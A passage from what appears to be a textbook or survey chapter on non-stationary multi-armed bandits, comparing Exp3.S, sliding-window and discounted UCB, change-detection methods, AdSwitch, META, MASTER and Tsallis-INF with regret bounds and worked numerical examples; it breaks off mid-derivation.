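The parameter γ acts as a learning rate, because it sets how strongly one reward moves the weights, and it also sets how often the algorithm draws an arm uniformly at random. A large γ makes the first term large, since the algorithm explores more and its weights are noisier. A small γ makes the second term large, since the algorithm relearns slowly after each switch. The best value is

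$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{K\bigl((S+1)\ln(KT)+e\bigr)}{(e-1)\,T}},$$

and the bound becomes $2.63\sqrt{KT\bigl((S+1)\ln(KT)+e\bigr)}$. This is $\tilde O(\sqrt{(S+1)KT})$, the best possible order up to logarithms, and it holds for any rewards an oblivious adversary might choose.

In the running example, S = 1 gives γ of about 0.037 and a bound of about 2,560. The bound would be about 7,700 with γ = 0.0064, which suits Exp3's static regret, and about 7,100 with γ = 0.2. The best γ increases with the number of switches. If γ stays fixed, the bound grows in proportion to S + 1 instead of its square root.

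Besbes and colleagues showed that Exp3.S also works for a variation budget if γ is larger still, of order $(KV\ln(KT)/T)^{1/3}$. Its dynamic regret is then of order $(KV\ln(KT))^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. For the running example, this γ is about 0.10, and the proof gives a regret bound of over 9,000. This bound is uninformative, because pulling the wrong arm in all 20,000 rounds would lose only 8,000.

### Sliding windows and discounts for UCB

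The same idea applied to UCB1 gives an index computed mostly from recent rewards. Garivier and Moulines analysed two versions. In sliding-window UCB, which they introduced, the learner uses only the last τ rounds. With $n_i(\tau)$ as the number of pulls of arm $i$ in that window and $\bar x_i(\tau)$ as their average reward, the index is

$$\bar x_i(\tau) + \sqrt{\frac{\xi\,\ln\min(t,\tau)}{n_i(\tau)}}.$$

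The constant ξ sets the width of the bonus, and their theorem requires ξ > ½. UCB1's bonus corresponds to ξ = 2.

In discounted UCB, an earlier proposal by Kocsis and Szepesvári, every past reward counts, but its weight shrinks by a factor λ in each round. The discounted pull count and average are

$$n_i(\lambda) = \sum_{s \le t}\lambda^{t-s}\,\mathbf 1\{I_s=i\}, \qquad \bar x_i(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n_i(\lambda)}\sum_{s\le t}\lambda^{t-s}\,x_{s,i}\,\mathbf 1\{I_s=i\},$$

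and the index is $\bar x_i(\lambda) + 2\sqrt{\xi\ln n(\lambda)/n_i(\lambda)}$, where $n(\lambda)$ is the sum of the discounted counts. The bonus has an extra factor of 2 because old rewards never quite disappear. In the proof, half of the bonus covers the error from old rewards and the other half covers noise. Discounting needs much less memory, since the learner only has to store two numbers per arm, whereas a window requires a record of the last τ pulls and rewards.

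Both versions correct the two weaknesses of UCB1. Old rewards soon stop mattering, so the learner leaves an arm whose mean has dropped. The learner also forgets its past pulls of an abandoned arm, so the arm's bonus rises and the learner tries it again. In the first half of the running example, UCB1 comes to pull arm 2 only about once in several hundred rounds. With a window of 890 rounds and ξ = 0.6, the learner pulls it about once in 48 rounds, however long the run is.

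Garivier and Moulines bound the number of times the learner pulls arm $i$ while another arm is better. For the sliding window the bound is roughly

$$\frac{4\xi}{\Delta_i^2}\cdot\frac{T\ln\tau}{\tau} + \tau L ,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the smallest gap between arm $i$ and the best arm over all rounds in which arm $i$ is not the best. The run contains $T/\tau$ windows, and in each the learner must test the arm afresh, which takes on the order of $\ln\tau/\Delta_i^2$ pulls. After each of the L changes, the window contains misleading rewards for up to τ rounds. Balancing the two terms without regard to the gap gives their recommended settings:

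$$\tau = 2\sqrt{\frac{T\ln T}{L}}, \qquad \lambda = 1-\frac14\sqrt{\frac LT}.$$

The regret is then of order $\sqrt{LT\ln T}$ for the window and $\sqrt{LT}\,\ln T$ for the discount. In the running example, τ is about 890 and λ is about 0.998. With that discount, a reward from 566 rounds ago has 37% of the weight of a new one. If changes come at a constant rate, the best window does not grow with T, and the regret is linear in T. For one change per 1,000 rounds, the best window is about 166 rounds.

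### Both families match the minimax order in V

The analysis of Garivier and Moulines covers a limited number of abrupt changes. In *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, Wei and Srivastava (2021) extended it to variation budgets. They either restarted MOSS, a modified UCB index without the extra logarithm, every τ rounds or computed it over a sliding window of τ rounds, with $\tau = K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$. Both versions have dynamic regret of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which is the minimax order.

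The proof for restarts resembles the one for Rexp3, but it cannot simply apply MOSS's static regret bound, because MOSS has no guarantee for drifting means. Instead, it uses the fact that no mean moves by more than $V_j$ within a batch. The proof compares each arm with the best arm at the moment in the batch when the best arm's mean is highest. Any arm less than $2V_j$ behind at that moment adds at most $3V_j$ of regret per round. Every other arm stays worse than that best arm throughout the batch, so the proof can treat the two as arms with a fixed but slightly smaller gap. The total regret is at most $3\tau V$ plus MOSS's stationary bound for each batch.

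Discounted UCB reaches the same order up to an extra factor of $\ln T$. Wei and Srivastava attribute this factor to old rewards, which discounting never removes completely.

So once the learner knows V, both families reach order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors at most. The constants in the UCB proofs are even less useful than those for Rexp3. MOSS's stationary bound is $49\sqrt{K\tau}$, and in the running example the bound for restarted MOSS is about 46,000, more than twice the largest possible total reward.

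### Where sliding-window UCB falls short

The two families differ when the learner knows the number of changes instead of V. The constants in Garivier and Moulines's bound contain $1/\Delta_i^2$, so the bound says little about problems with very small gaps. Exp3.S's bound has no such term. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, showed that this is a real weakness of sliding-window UCB and not only of its analysis. Even if the means change at most once, sliding-window UCB with UCB1's bonus has a worst-case dynamic regret of at least

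$$\frac{T^{2/3}\,\sqrt[3]{K\ln T}}{20},$$

or $T/20$ if that is smaller, whatever the window. Exp3.S's regret on the same problems is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT)}$.

The proof uses two problems with noiseless rewards, one where short windows do badly and one where long windows do. The window of 890 rounds is an example.

Suppose arm 1 always pays 0.18 and arm 2 always pays 0. The window is full after 890 rounds, and the bonuses then stop shrinking. Unless arm 2 has had at least 15% of the pulls in the window, its bonus outweighs the 0.18 gap and it has the higher index. The learner therefore pulls arm 2 in at least 13% of the remaining rounds and loses about 450 in reward by round 20,000. A longer window would reduce this loss.

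A learner that uses a sliding window can get stuck on the worse arm after a change. For example, if both arms give a reward of 0 for 200 rounds, the learner pulls each of them 100 times and their indices are tied. Then one arm starts to give 1 and the other 0.37. If the learner happens to pull the arm that gives 0.37, that arm's average rises faster than its bonus shrinks, so its index stays ahead. The better arm still has 100 zeros in its record and the same bonus as before. The learner therefore keeps pulling the worse arm until the old zeros begin to leave the window, which takes 691 rounds and loses about 435 in reward. With a longer window, the learner stays stuck for longer. An adversary can also choose the better arm to be one that the tie-breaking rule selects at most half the time.

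As the window τ grows, the loss from a small gap shrinks in proportion to $T\sqrt{K\ln\tau/\tau}$, and the loss from the lock grows in proportion to τ. Ignoring logarithms and the dependence on K, the best window is of order $T^{2/3}$, and the regret is then of the same order. The shorter window that Garivier and Moulines recommend has worst-case regret of order at least $T^{3/4}$.

A lock causes far more regret for an algorithm that never forgets. With random tie-breaking, a similar construction gives UCB1 a regret of at least about 7,360 at K = 2 and T = 20,000. Mendelson and Tadmor also proved that, for every value of ε, the ε-greedy rule can have regret of at least $T/8$ after a single change.

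The weakness does not conflict with the results for variation budgets. A budget of constant size forces regret of order $T^{2/3}$ on every algorithm, so a window with regret of order $T^{2/3}$ achieves the best possible order. Its order is worse than necessary only when the learner can count on few changes. In practice the difference may be slow to appear. With two arms, the proved lower bound on the regret of sliding-window UCB exceeds the proved upper bound for Exp3.S only after about ten trillion rounds.

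### How the algorithms compare in practice

Besbes and colleagues tested Rexp3 on two arms whose means follow opposite sine waves, with a budget of $V = 3$. They ran it for 3,000 to 40,000 rounds, repeating each length 20,000 times. Regret grew as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$. They then let the budget grow with the number of rounds, as $V = 3T^\beta$, for which the predicted regret exponent is $(2+\beta)/3$. The last column of the table comes from the longer Exp3.S runs they published later, which used somewhat different sine waves.

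| β | Predicted exponent | Rexp3, up to 40,000 rounds | Retuned Exp3.S, up to 300 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.98 | |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.00 | |

Rexp3's regret grew faster than predicted at every β, probably because the runs were short. At β = 0.5 and T = 40,000, V is 600 and a batch lasts only 19 rounds, in which Exp3 can learn almost nothing. Tuning also matters. At β = 0.5, the best arm changes more often as the run gets longer, and Exp3.S had linear regret (an exponent of 1) with its original tuning, which is meant for a fixed number of switches.

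Garivier and Moulines compared the stochastic and adversarial families on their three-armed problem with 10,000 rounds and two changes, after tuning each algorithm to the length of the run and the number of changes. Both of their UCB variants returned to the best arm much faster than Exp3.S after a change. On two arms with smoothly oscillating means, Exp3.S followed the cycles less closely than the UCB variants and had larger regret.

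Wei and Srivastava found the same ordering in a larger comparison. They ran each algorithm 500 times on three arms with rewards of 0 or 1. The mean rewards followed random walks in one experiment (V = 8.09) and sine waves in the other (V = 3). Restarted MOSS, sliding-window MOSS and discounted UCB all had lower regret than Rexp3 and Exp3.S. Discounted Thompson sampling did best while the best arm stayed the same, but it lost more each time the best arm changed and finished with higher regret than the two MOSS variants.

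The running example illustrates the sizes involved. The last column gives rough estimates, calculated mostly by replacing random quantities with their averages, as for UCB1 and Exp3 earlier.

| Algorithm | What the learner knows | Setting | Proved bound | Estimated dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | T | γ = 0.0064 | 4,440 | 3,700 |
| UCB1 | nothing | | | 3,050 |
| Rexp3 | T, V = 0.8 | 21 batches, γ = 0.029 | 3,500 | 1,250 |
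| Exp3.S | T, S = 1 | γ = 0.037 | 2,560 | 500 |
| Sliding-window UCB | T, L = 1 | τ = 890, ξ = 0.6 | 2,900 | 280 |

Rexp3 is at a disadvantage here because it is given only V, which allows dozens of small changes, whereas the algorithms in the last two rows are given a limit of one change. The comparison between Exp3.S and sliding-window UCB is fairer, but its result depends on the width of the UCB bonus. With UCB1's ξ = 2, sliding-window UCB has an estimated regret of about 500, the same as Exp3.S.

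UCB variants probably do better in these tests because they average observed rewards, while Exp3-type algorithms divide each reward by the probability of pulling that arm, which makes their estimates much noisier. Exp3-type algorithms also keep making uniformly random pulls at a fixed rate, even when one arm is far ahead. Wei and Srivastava add that Exp3-type algorithms need bounded rewards, whereas a UCB index with a more robust average also works for rewards with occasional extreme values.

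All of these tests used random rewards whose means followed a path fixed in advance. Sliding-window UCB is deterministic once its tie-breaking rule is fixed, so an adversary that knows the algorithm can prepare a table of rewards on which sliding-window UCB earns nothing in 20,000 rounds. On the same table, the average total reward of Exp3.S would be at most about 2,560 below that of the best sequence of arms with one switch.

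## Unknown changes in stochastic bandits: detection and scheduled re-checking

Rexp3, Exp3.S and sliding-window UCB each need a value for V, S or L before the run starts, and in most applications that value is unknown. The learner can't count the changes as they happen, because an improvement in an arm it has stopped pulling doesn't show in its data. It has to pull the arm again to check, and it loses reward whenever the arm is still worse. How often it should check depends on how often arms improve, which the learner doesn't know.

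### Letting a bandit choose the window

One approach is to treat the choice of window as a bandit problem, which Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu call bandit-over-bandit. The learner divides the run into blocks of $H$ rounds and makes a short list of window lengths. Before each block, a copy of Exp3 picks a window from the list. Sliding-window UCB uses that window for the whole block, and Exp3 then receives the block's total reward as the reward for its pick. Exp3 suits this choice because the same window may do well in one block and badly in the next, so its reward has no fixed mean.

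Longer blocks increase Exp3's regret but reduce the total loss from relearning. With blocks of length $H$, Exp3 makes $T/H$ choices, each with a reward of up to $H$, so its regret is about $H\sqrt{T/H} = \sqrt{TH}$. Each block starts from nothing and loses on the order of $\sqrt H$ to relearning, or $T/\sqrt H$ over the run. The two losses are equal at $H = \sqrt T$, where both are $T^{3/4}$.

The published guarantees include this term. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a regret of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3} + T^{3/4}$ for the method in linear bandits, where an arm's mean reward is a linear function of known features and V measures how much that function moves. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) gives the order as $\sqrt{ST} + T^{3/4}$ with Exp3.S at the lower level.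 At T = 20,000, $T^{3/4}$ is about 1,680. It is the smaller term in the first bound only when V exceeds $T^{1/4}$, which is about 12 here, and the running example has V = 0.8.

### Testing for a change and restarting

A more direct approach is to run UCB as though the means were fixed, test the rewards for signs of a change, and start again from scratch when the test finds one. A common choice is the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test. Take the $n$ rewards of one arm since the last restart and write $\bar x_{a:b}$ for the average of rewards $a$ to $b$. The test compares every way of splitting the record in two, and signals a change if

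$$\max_{1\le k<n}\Bigl[k\,\mathrm{kl}(\bar x_{1:k},\bar x_{1:n}) + (n-k)\,\mathrm{kl}(\bar x_{k+1:n},\bar x_{1:n})\Bigr] \;\ge\; \ln\frac{n^{3/2}}{\delta}.$$

The left side is large when two separate averages fit the rewards much better than one. The number δ controls how often the test raises a false alarm. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold with $\delta = 1/\sqrt T$ in its experiments.

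In the running example, arm 1's record holds about 9,900 rewards at round 10,000, and the threshold is about 18.8. Each reward after the change adds about 1.76 to the left side of the test, so the test signals after about 11 pulls. Those pulls lose about 4 in total. UCB1 then restarts and loses about 38 learning that arm 2 is better, about the same as it lost in the first half learning that arm 1 was better. The total loss is about 80, compared with 280 for sliding-window UCB with the right window and 3,050 for UCB1 alone.

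An improvement in an arm that the learner rarely pulls is harder to detect. Suppose arm 1 stays at 0.5 while arm 2 rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and stays there. To be sure of noticing, the learner has to pull every arm now and then regardless of its past rewards, which is called forced exploration. If it pulls each arm once every $H$ rounds, the test needs about eight rewards from arm 2 after the rise, so the learner loses 0.4 per round for about $8H$ rounds, or $3.2H$ in all. The forced pulls of whichever arm is worse lose about $8{,}000/H$ over the run. The sum is smallest at $H = 50$, where each part is 160. As with noise-free rewards, the best $H$ and the total loss both grow as $\sqrt T$ in longer runs. Much of the loss remains even if no arm ever improves, and Theorem 31.2 shows that a learner must accept such a loss to be able to notice changes.

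With more changes the learner should check more often. Gerogiannis and colleagues' method, detection-augmented learning (DAL), handles this by raising the frequency of forced pulls in proportion to $\sqrt k$ after its $(k-1)$th restart, so that the number of restarts stands in for the unknown number of changes. Any stationary bandit algorithm can fill the role of UCB. If $R(n)$ bounds its regret over $n$ rounds with fixed means, DAL's dynamic regret on K arms is, up to logarithms, of order

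$$(L+1)\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{L+1}\right) + \sqrt{K(L+1)T}.$$

Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, had developed this modular analysis for K-armed bandits.

The guarantee assumes that every change shifts some monitored arm's mean by an amount that does not vanish as T grows, and that successive changes are far enough apart for the forced pulls to collect enough rewards before and after each one. The learner doesn't need to know the size of the shifts or the spacing between changes, but the theorem doesn't cover environments that violate these assumptions. The spacing condition is severe. In the theorem's schedule, a cycle of forced pulls takes $2(\ln T)^2\sqrt{KT/k}$ rounds, which is about 39,000 for K = 2, T = 20,000 and $k = 1$. The running example would end before the second forced pull of either arm.

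When a change is too small or too close to another to be detected, it also makes later changes harder to detect, because it distorts the average that the test compares new rewards with. Suppose an arm's mean reward is 0.5 for 500 pulls and then 0.6 for 500 pulls. The left side of the test is about 5, below the 15 needed for detection. If the mean then falls back to 0.5, the test compares the new rewards with an old average of 0.55, so the drop looks half as large as it is and each new reward provides only about a quarter of the evidence. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* analyses this effect in the simpler problem of tracking one moving mean. Its algorithm deliberately ignores shifts smaller than the uncertainty in the current average, which add little error, and restarts only for larger ones. It needs no assumption about the size or spacing of changes.

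### Re-checking rejected arms at several scales

Forced pulls at a fixed rate work well for only one size of change. A large improvement takes few pulls to confirm, but missing it adds a lot of regret per round, so the learner should check for it often and briefly. A small improvement takes many pulls to confirm, but missing it adds little regret per round, so long, infrequent checks are enough.

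AdSwitch, which Auer, Gajane and Ortner published for any number of arms in 2019, combines checks of all lengths. It achieves the optimal order of regret for L changes without knowing L or assuming anything about the size or spacing of the changes. According to *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022), the algorithm pulls the arms in a good set in turn and moves an arm to the bad set when the rewards imply that it cannot be the best. From time to time, it pulls a bad arm again for a while. If the rewards reveal a change, it returns every arm to the good set and starts a new episode.

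In each round of episode $s$, their variant, ArmSwitch, starts a re-check of each bad arm with probability $\varepsilon\sqrt{s/(KT)}$ for each ε = ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The re-check lasts for about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls, the number needed to notice a difference of ε. For K = 2 and T = 20,000, the first episode looks like this, leaving out logarithms and constants.

| ε | Pulls in a re-check | Average rounds between re-checks | Most a re-check can lose |
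|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 400 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 800 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 1,600 | 8 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 3,200 | 16 |
| 1/32 | 1,024 | 6,400 | 32 |

The last column is $1/\varepsilon$. If the arm is still worse by some gap Δ larger than ε, the algorithm can drop it again after about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls, having lost about $1/\Delta$. If Δ is smaller than ε, the whole re-check loses $\Delta/\varepsilon^2$. Both losses are below $1/\varepsilon$.

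The schedule balances two losses:

- **Checking.** A re-check at scale ε loses at most $1/\varepsilon$ and starts with probability $\varepsilon\sqrt{s/(KT)}$, so each scale loses at most $\sqrt{s/(KT)}$ per arm per round, whatever ε is. Over K arms and T rounds that makes $\sqrt{sKT}$, times the number of scales, which is about $\log_2 T$.
- **Noticing late.** If a bad arm is now better than the others by ε, the next re-check long enough to reveal it starts after about $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{KT/s}$ rounds. The learner loses ε in each of them, or $\sqrt{KT/s}$ in total, again whatever ε is. Adding this up over episodes $1$ to $S+1$ gives about $2\sqrt{(S+1)KT}$.

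Both calculations use the episode number $s$ in place of the number of changes, and the algorithm checks more often only as it detects changes.

Unlike AdSwitch, ArmSwitch starts a new episode only when the best arm must have changed, not whenever some mean has moved. Its regret is therefore of order $\sqrt{(S+1)KT}$ up to logarithms, where S is the number of times the best arm changes. In the running example with the extra arm that alternates between 0.1 and 0.3, L is about 20,000, so the bound based on L is of order 35,000, which is more than the total reward available. S is still 1, so the bound based on S is of order 350.

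ArmSwitch cannot rely on simple averages, because the mean rewards may change in every round. If an arm gives high rewards only in odd rounds, a learner that happens to pull it in those rounds will overestimate it. ArmSwitch therefore chooses at random among the arms it is considering and compares two arms by their total rewards over the same stretch of rounds, adjusted for the probability of pulling each.

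### When the best arm changes and nothing needs relearning

Even S can overstate the difficulty. Take two arms and T = 20,000. Arm 1 always has mean 0.5, and arm 2's mean switches between 0.51 and 0.49 every 100 rounds, so the best arm changes 199 times. But a learner that always pulls arm 1 loses 0.01 in half of the rounds, or 100 in total. Two arms with fixed means can force more regret than that, on the order of 200.

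Suk and Kpotufe's measure makes this precise. An arm $i$ has significant regret over rounds $s_1$ to $s_2$ if

$$\sum_{t=s_1}^{s_2}\Bigl(\max_j\mu_{t,j}-\mu_{t,i}\Bigr)\;\ge\;\sqrt{K(s_2-s_1)}.$$

The right side is roughly what a learner must expect to lose over a stretch of that length just from learning which arm is best. An arm is safe if its regret never crosses this threshold. A significant shift happens at the first round by which every arm has had significant regret over some stretch since the last significant shift. In the example, arm 1 is always safe, so there are no significant shifts. The measures compare as follows, with constants set to 1.

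| Measure of change | Value in the example | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the means, L | 199 | 2,800 |
| Changes of the best arm, S | 199 | 2,800 |
| Total movement, V | 4 | 1,500 |
| Significant shifts | 0 | 200 |

An arm can be safe without ever being the best. If a third arm moves opposite to arm 2, so that one of them is always at 0.51, arm 1 loses 0.01 in every round, or 200 in total. It is still safe because the limit for three arms over the whole run is about 245. Suk gives a similar example.

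Suk and Kpotufe's META algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{(\tilde L+1)KT}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $\tilde L$ is the number of significant shifts. It does not need to know $\tilde L$ or anything else about the changes. Like ArmSwitch, it discards arms and returns to them at random times. In an episode that has lasted $r$ rounds, it starts a replay of length $m$ with probability $1/\sqrt{mr}$, for $m$ = 2, 4, 8 and so on. A replay brings every arm back into play. META estimates the gaps between pairs of arms, so a change shared by all arms has no effect. It starts a new episode only once it has ruled out every arm. The bound also implies regret of order $\sqrt{KT} + (KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ under a variation budget $V$. Suk later proved that META also achieves the best order for smoothly drifting gaps without knowing how smooth they are.

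All of this holds for rewards that an oblivious adversary fixes in advance, as long as the learner is compared with the arm that has the best mean in each round. Competing with every possible comparison sequence at once is harder.

META's main bound, however, contains a factor of $(\ln T)^3$. Even with two arms, no significant shifts and its unspecified constant set to 1, the bound exceeds T until T reaches about 70 million. A variant with a different threshold has smaller logarithmic factors, and the same calculation gives a bound of about 4,900 at T = 20,000.

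### MASTER, a wrapper for any stationary algorithm

AdSwitch and its successors are designed specifically for choosing among arms. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) sought a method that could be added to almost any learning algorithm with a good guarantee in stationary environments, including UCB1 and algorithms for reinforcement learning, where actions also change the state of the environment. Their method, MASTER, requires the base algorithm to produce an optimistic estimate of the best available reward in each round, as UCB1 does with its largest index.

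MASTER works in blocks whose lengths are powers of two. It divides each block into stretches of every shorter power of two, and in each stretch it starts a fresh copy of the base algorithm with a set probability. A block of 1,024 rounds, for example, contains 64 stretches of 16 rounds. Each gets a copy with a probability of about $\sqrt{16/1024} = 1/8$, so about eight of these short copies run, covering about 128 rounds. When several copies overlap, MASTER runs the shortest and pauses the others. The short copies start without past data and explore every arm again, so they serve the same purpose as AdSwitch's re-checks.

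MASTER restarts everything when either of two tests detects a change. When a copy finishes, the first test compares its average reward with the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. If the reward is higher by a set margin, some arm gives a higher average reward than the estimates allowed, so an arm has probably improved. In every round, the second test compares the average optimistic estimate with the average reward since the block began. If the reward is lower by a set margin, the arms in use have probably got worse. Wei and Luo stated that MASTER, without needing L or V as inputs, has regret of order $\min\{\sqrt{LT},\,V^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\}$ up to logarithms, leaving out K and counting L as at least 1.

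The margins turn out to be enormous. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, pointed out that both sides of each comparison lie between 0 and 1, so a margin above 1 can never be crossed. For a copy that runs for all of T rounds, the margin in the test for improved arms is at least

$$\frac{54\,(\log_2 T+1)\,\ln T}{\sqrt T}.$$

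At T = 20,000 this margin is 58. It falls to 1 only at about 1.24 billion rounds, or at 143 billion with the settings that Wei and Luo propose for a two-armed bandit. The margin in the other test is a third as large, so by the same arithmetic that test still cannot trigger below about 80 million rounds. The regret bound exceeds T until T is about $4\times10^{14}$.

They then ran MASTER and a learner that combines a KL-based UCB index, forced exploration and the GLR test on five arms for 100,000 rounds, repeating each setting 4,000 times. In one set of problems, each change shifted the mean rewards of randomly selected arms by 0.1 to 0.4. In the other, the worst arm overtook the best by only 0.005 to 0.05. The table gives the average number of changes each algorithm declared, which may include false alarms.

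| Evenly spaced changes in the run | MASTER, either problem | GLR learner, large changes | GLR learner, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 0 | 69.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 136.9 | 83.8 |

MASTER never restarted. On the problems with large changes, its regret was close to that of a learner that forgets everything in a random 5% of rounds. The GLR learner did much better overall but missed most of the small changes. With ten changes, each stretch between changes lasts about 9,000 rounds. The gap that is hardest to find in that time is about 0.02, which is within the range of the small changes.

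A second problem is in the proof of MASTER's regret bound, where Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, argue that one lemma is wrong. The proof has to limit how long MASTER can go without running a short copy that would expose a change. It considers only rounds before the block ends, but treats the coin tosses as independent, each with its original probability. A block ends early when a test succeeds, which depends on which copies the coin tosses started, so looking only at blocks that are still running changes the probabilities. Gerogiannis et al. see no easy repair. They are proposing a rival method, but the argument about the margins is simple arithmetic and the flaw in the lemma looks real. The rate itself is not in doubt for K-armed bandits, because ArmSwitch and META reach it through separate proofs.

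### Experiments with detection-augmented learners

The rival method is DAL, and its October 2026 experiments are the broadest test of change detection in bandits so far. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran it for 50,000 rounds in nine kinds of bandit problem, averaging over 15 runs. In three conditions the changes came at random times, with about 660, 76 or 9 expected per run, and a fourth condition used steady drift. None of the synthetic problems was a plain K-armed bandit. The closest had 12 arms arranged in a ring, where each pull also revealed the rewards of the two neighbouring arms. They also used nine real datasets, including clinical-trial records, advertising logs and stock prices.

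DAL had lower regret than its competitors across the synthetic problems, including those given the amount of change in advance, and was best or close to best on the real data. Its lead was largest when there were few changes and shrank as changes became more frequent and it missed more of them. The experiments don't enforce the spacing between changes that the theorem assumes. The tested algorithm also differs from the analysed one in a way that probably matters a great deal. In problems with finitely many actions, its detector uses rewards from both the learner's ordinary pulls and the forced ones, whereas the theorem assumes it uses only the forced ones.

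A separate experiment compared DAL with WeightUCB on problems whose parameters followed a random walk. WeightUCB discounts old rewards and was given the true amount of variation. With the smallest steps, its regret was 3.4 times DAL's in one type of problem and 7.3 times in another. With large steps, WeightUCB had lower regret than DAL in two of the three types, because DAL's estimates went stale before its test could gather enough evidence for a restart.

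Forced pulls are easiest to judge when the detector has no other data. In a linear bandit with 50,000 rounds and an average of 9.3 changes, DAL with forced pulls in a fixed rotation detected an average of 5.1 changes, with an average delay of 1,624 rounds. Gerogiannis and colleagues then used a UCB-style rule to choose which action to probe, favouring those whose rewards already showed some evidence of a change. Detections rose to 6.3 and the average delay fell to 1,030 rounds, but regret barely changed, going from 3,055 to 3,083. Over a million rounds, the same rule cut the delay from 7,482 rounds to 3,288 and regret by about 13%.

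## One algorithm for several kinds of environment

UCB1 has logarithmic regret when the means are fixed, but an adversary who knows the algorithm can hold its total reward at zero. Exp3 has a regret guarantee for any sequence of rewards, but its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ even on easy stationary problems. One algorithm with both guarantees would be useful when the source of the rewards is unknown.

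### SAO: assume fixed means and keep checking

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, gave the first such algorithm, SAO (for "stochastic and adversarial optimal"). It starts by assuming that the means are fixed and switches permanently to Exp3.P if the rewards contradict that assumption. The version for two arms has three phases.

1. **Exploration.** The learner picks an arm by a fair coin toss in each round $t$, until the estimated averages of the two arms differ by at least $288\ln T/\sqrt t$. Let $m$ be the number of rounds this takes, and call the arm that looks better arm 1.
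2. **Exploitation.** In round $t$ the learner pulls arm 2 with probability $m/(2t)$ and arm 1 otherwise. After every round it checks whether the rewards still look like draws from fixed means.
3. **Adversarial phase.** If a check fails, the learner runs Exp3.P for the rest of the run.

One check is whether the difference between the arms has stayed between a third and five thirds of the difference that ended the exploration. In the running example, this check would fail some time after arm 1's mean drops. The other check compares two estimates of the same arm's mean: the plain average of its observed rewards and an importance-weighted average over all rounds. If the means are fixed, the estimates differ only by noise. If arm 2 improves during exploitation, the estimates diverge, because its plain average consists mostly of rewards from the exploration phase.

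The checks must be strict enough that an adversary who passes them can cause little regret, but loose enough that arms with fixed means pass them even though the learner rarely pulls arm 2. Bubeck and Slivkins were surprised that both are possible. For K arms, SAO's expected regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}\,(\ln T)^{3/2}\ln K$ against any adversary, and of order $K(\ln T)^2\ln K/\Delta$ when the means are fixed and Δ is the smallest gap.

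The constants make SAO impractical. With a gap of 0.4, the exploration phase of the two-armed version lasts about $(720\ln T)^2$ rounds, so the learner is still choosing between the arms uniformly at random after 180 million rounds. Bubeck and Slivkins call their solution a "theoretical proof of concept".

### Tsallis-INF: one update for both cases

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, showed that the learner can do without checks. Their algorithm is the $q=2$ case of INF, applied to losses and with a step size that shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$. Let $\hat Y_i$ be arm $i$'s estimated total loss before round $t$, where the learner estimates each loss by importance weighting as in Exp3. The learner then pulls arm $i$ with probability

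$$p_{t,i} = \frac{t}{(\hat Y_i - x)^2},$$

where $x$ is the number below all the $\hat Y_i$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. That is the whole algorithm. It has no forced exploration and doesn't need to know T.

In the first half of the running example, arm 2's total loss is about 4,000 higher than arm 1's by round 10,000, so the formula gives arm 2 a probability of about 0.0006. In general, an arm that is worse by Δ has a probability of about $1/(\Delta^2t)$. Summed over $T$ rounds, this gives about $\ln T/\Delta^2$ pulls, the same order as UCB1. Exp3 with its usual mixing pulls arm 2 with a probability of at least 0.003 in every round, even after the difference between the arms is clear.

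Against any adversary, Tsallis-INF's pseudo-regret is at most $4\sqrt{KT}+1$, or about 800 in the running example. If the means are fixed and there is a single best arm, its pseudo-regret is also at most

$$\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{4\ln T+12}{\Delta_i} + 4\ln T + \frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}} + \sqrt K + 8,$$

where $i^*$ is the best arm and $\Delta_{\min}$ the smallest gap. For a stationary problem with means of 0.9 and 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 171, slightly less than the bound of 186 for UCB1. A better loss estimate reduces the leading term to $\ln T/\Delta_i$, which is within a factor of two of Lai and Robbins's lower bound when the means are close to ½. In Zimmert and Seldin's experiments on stationary problems of that kind, Tsallis-INF had much lower regret than UCB1 and Exp3 and slightly higher regret than Thompson sampling.

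Both guarantees follow from a single inequality, in what Zimmert and Seldin call a self-bounding argument. Bubeck (2019), in *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits*, presents a short version. It starts from the fact that, for some constant $c$, the regret satisfies

$$\text{regret} \le c\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i\ne i^*}\sqrt{\frac{p_{t,i}}{t}}.$$

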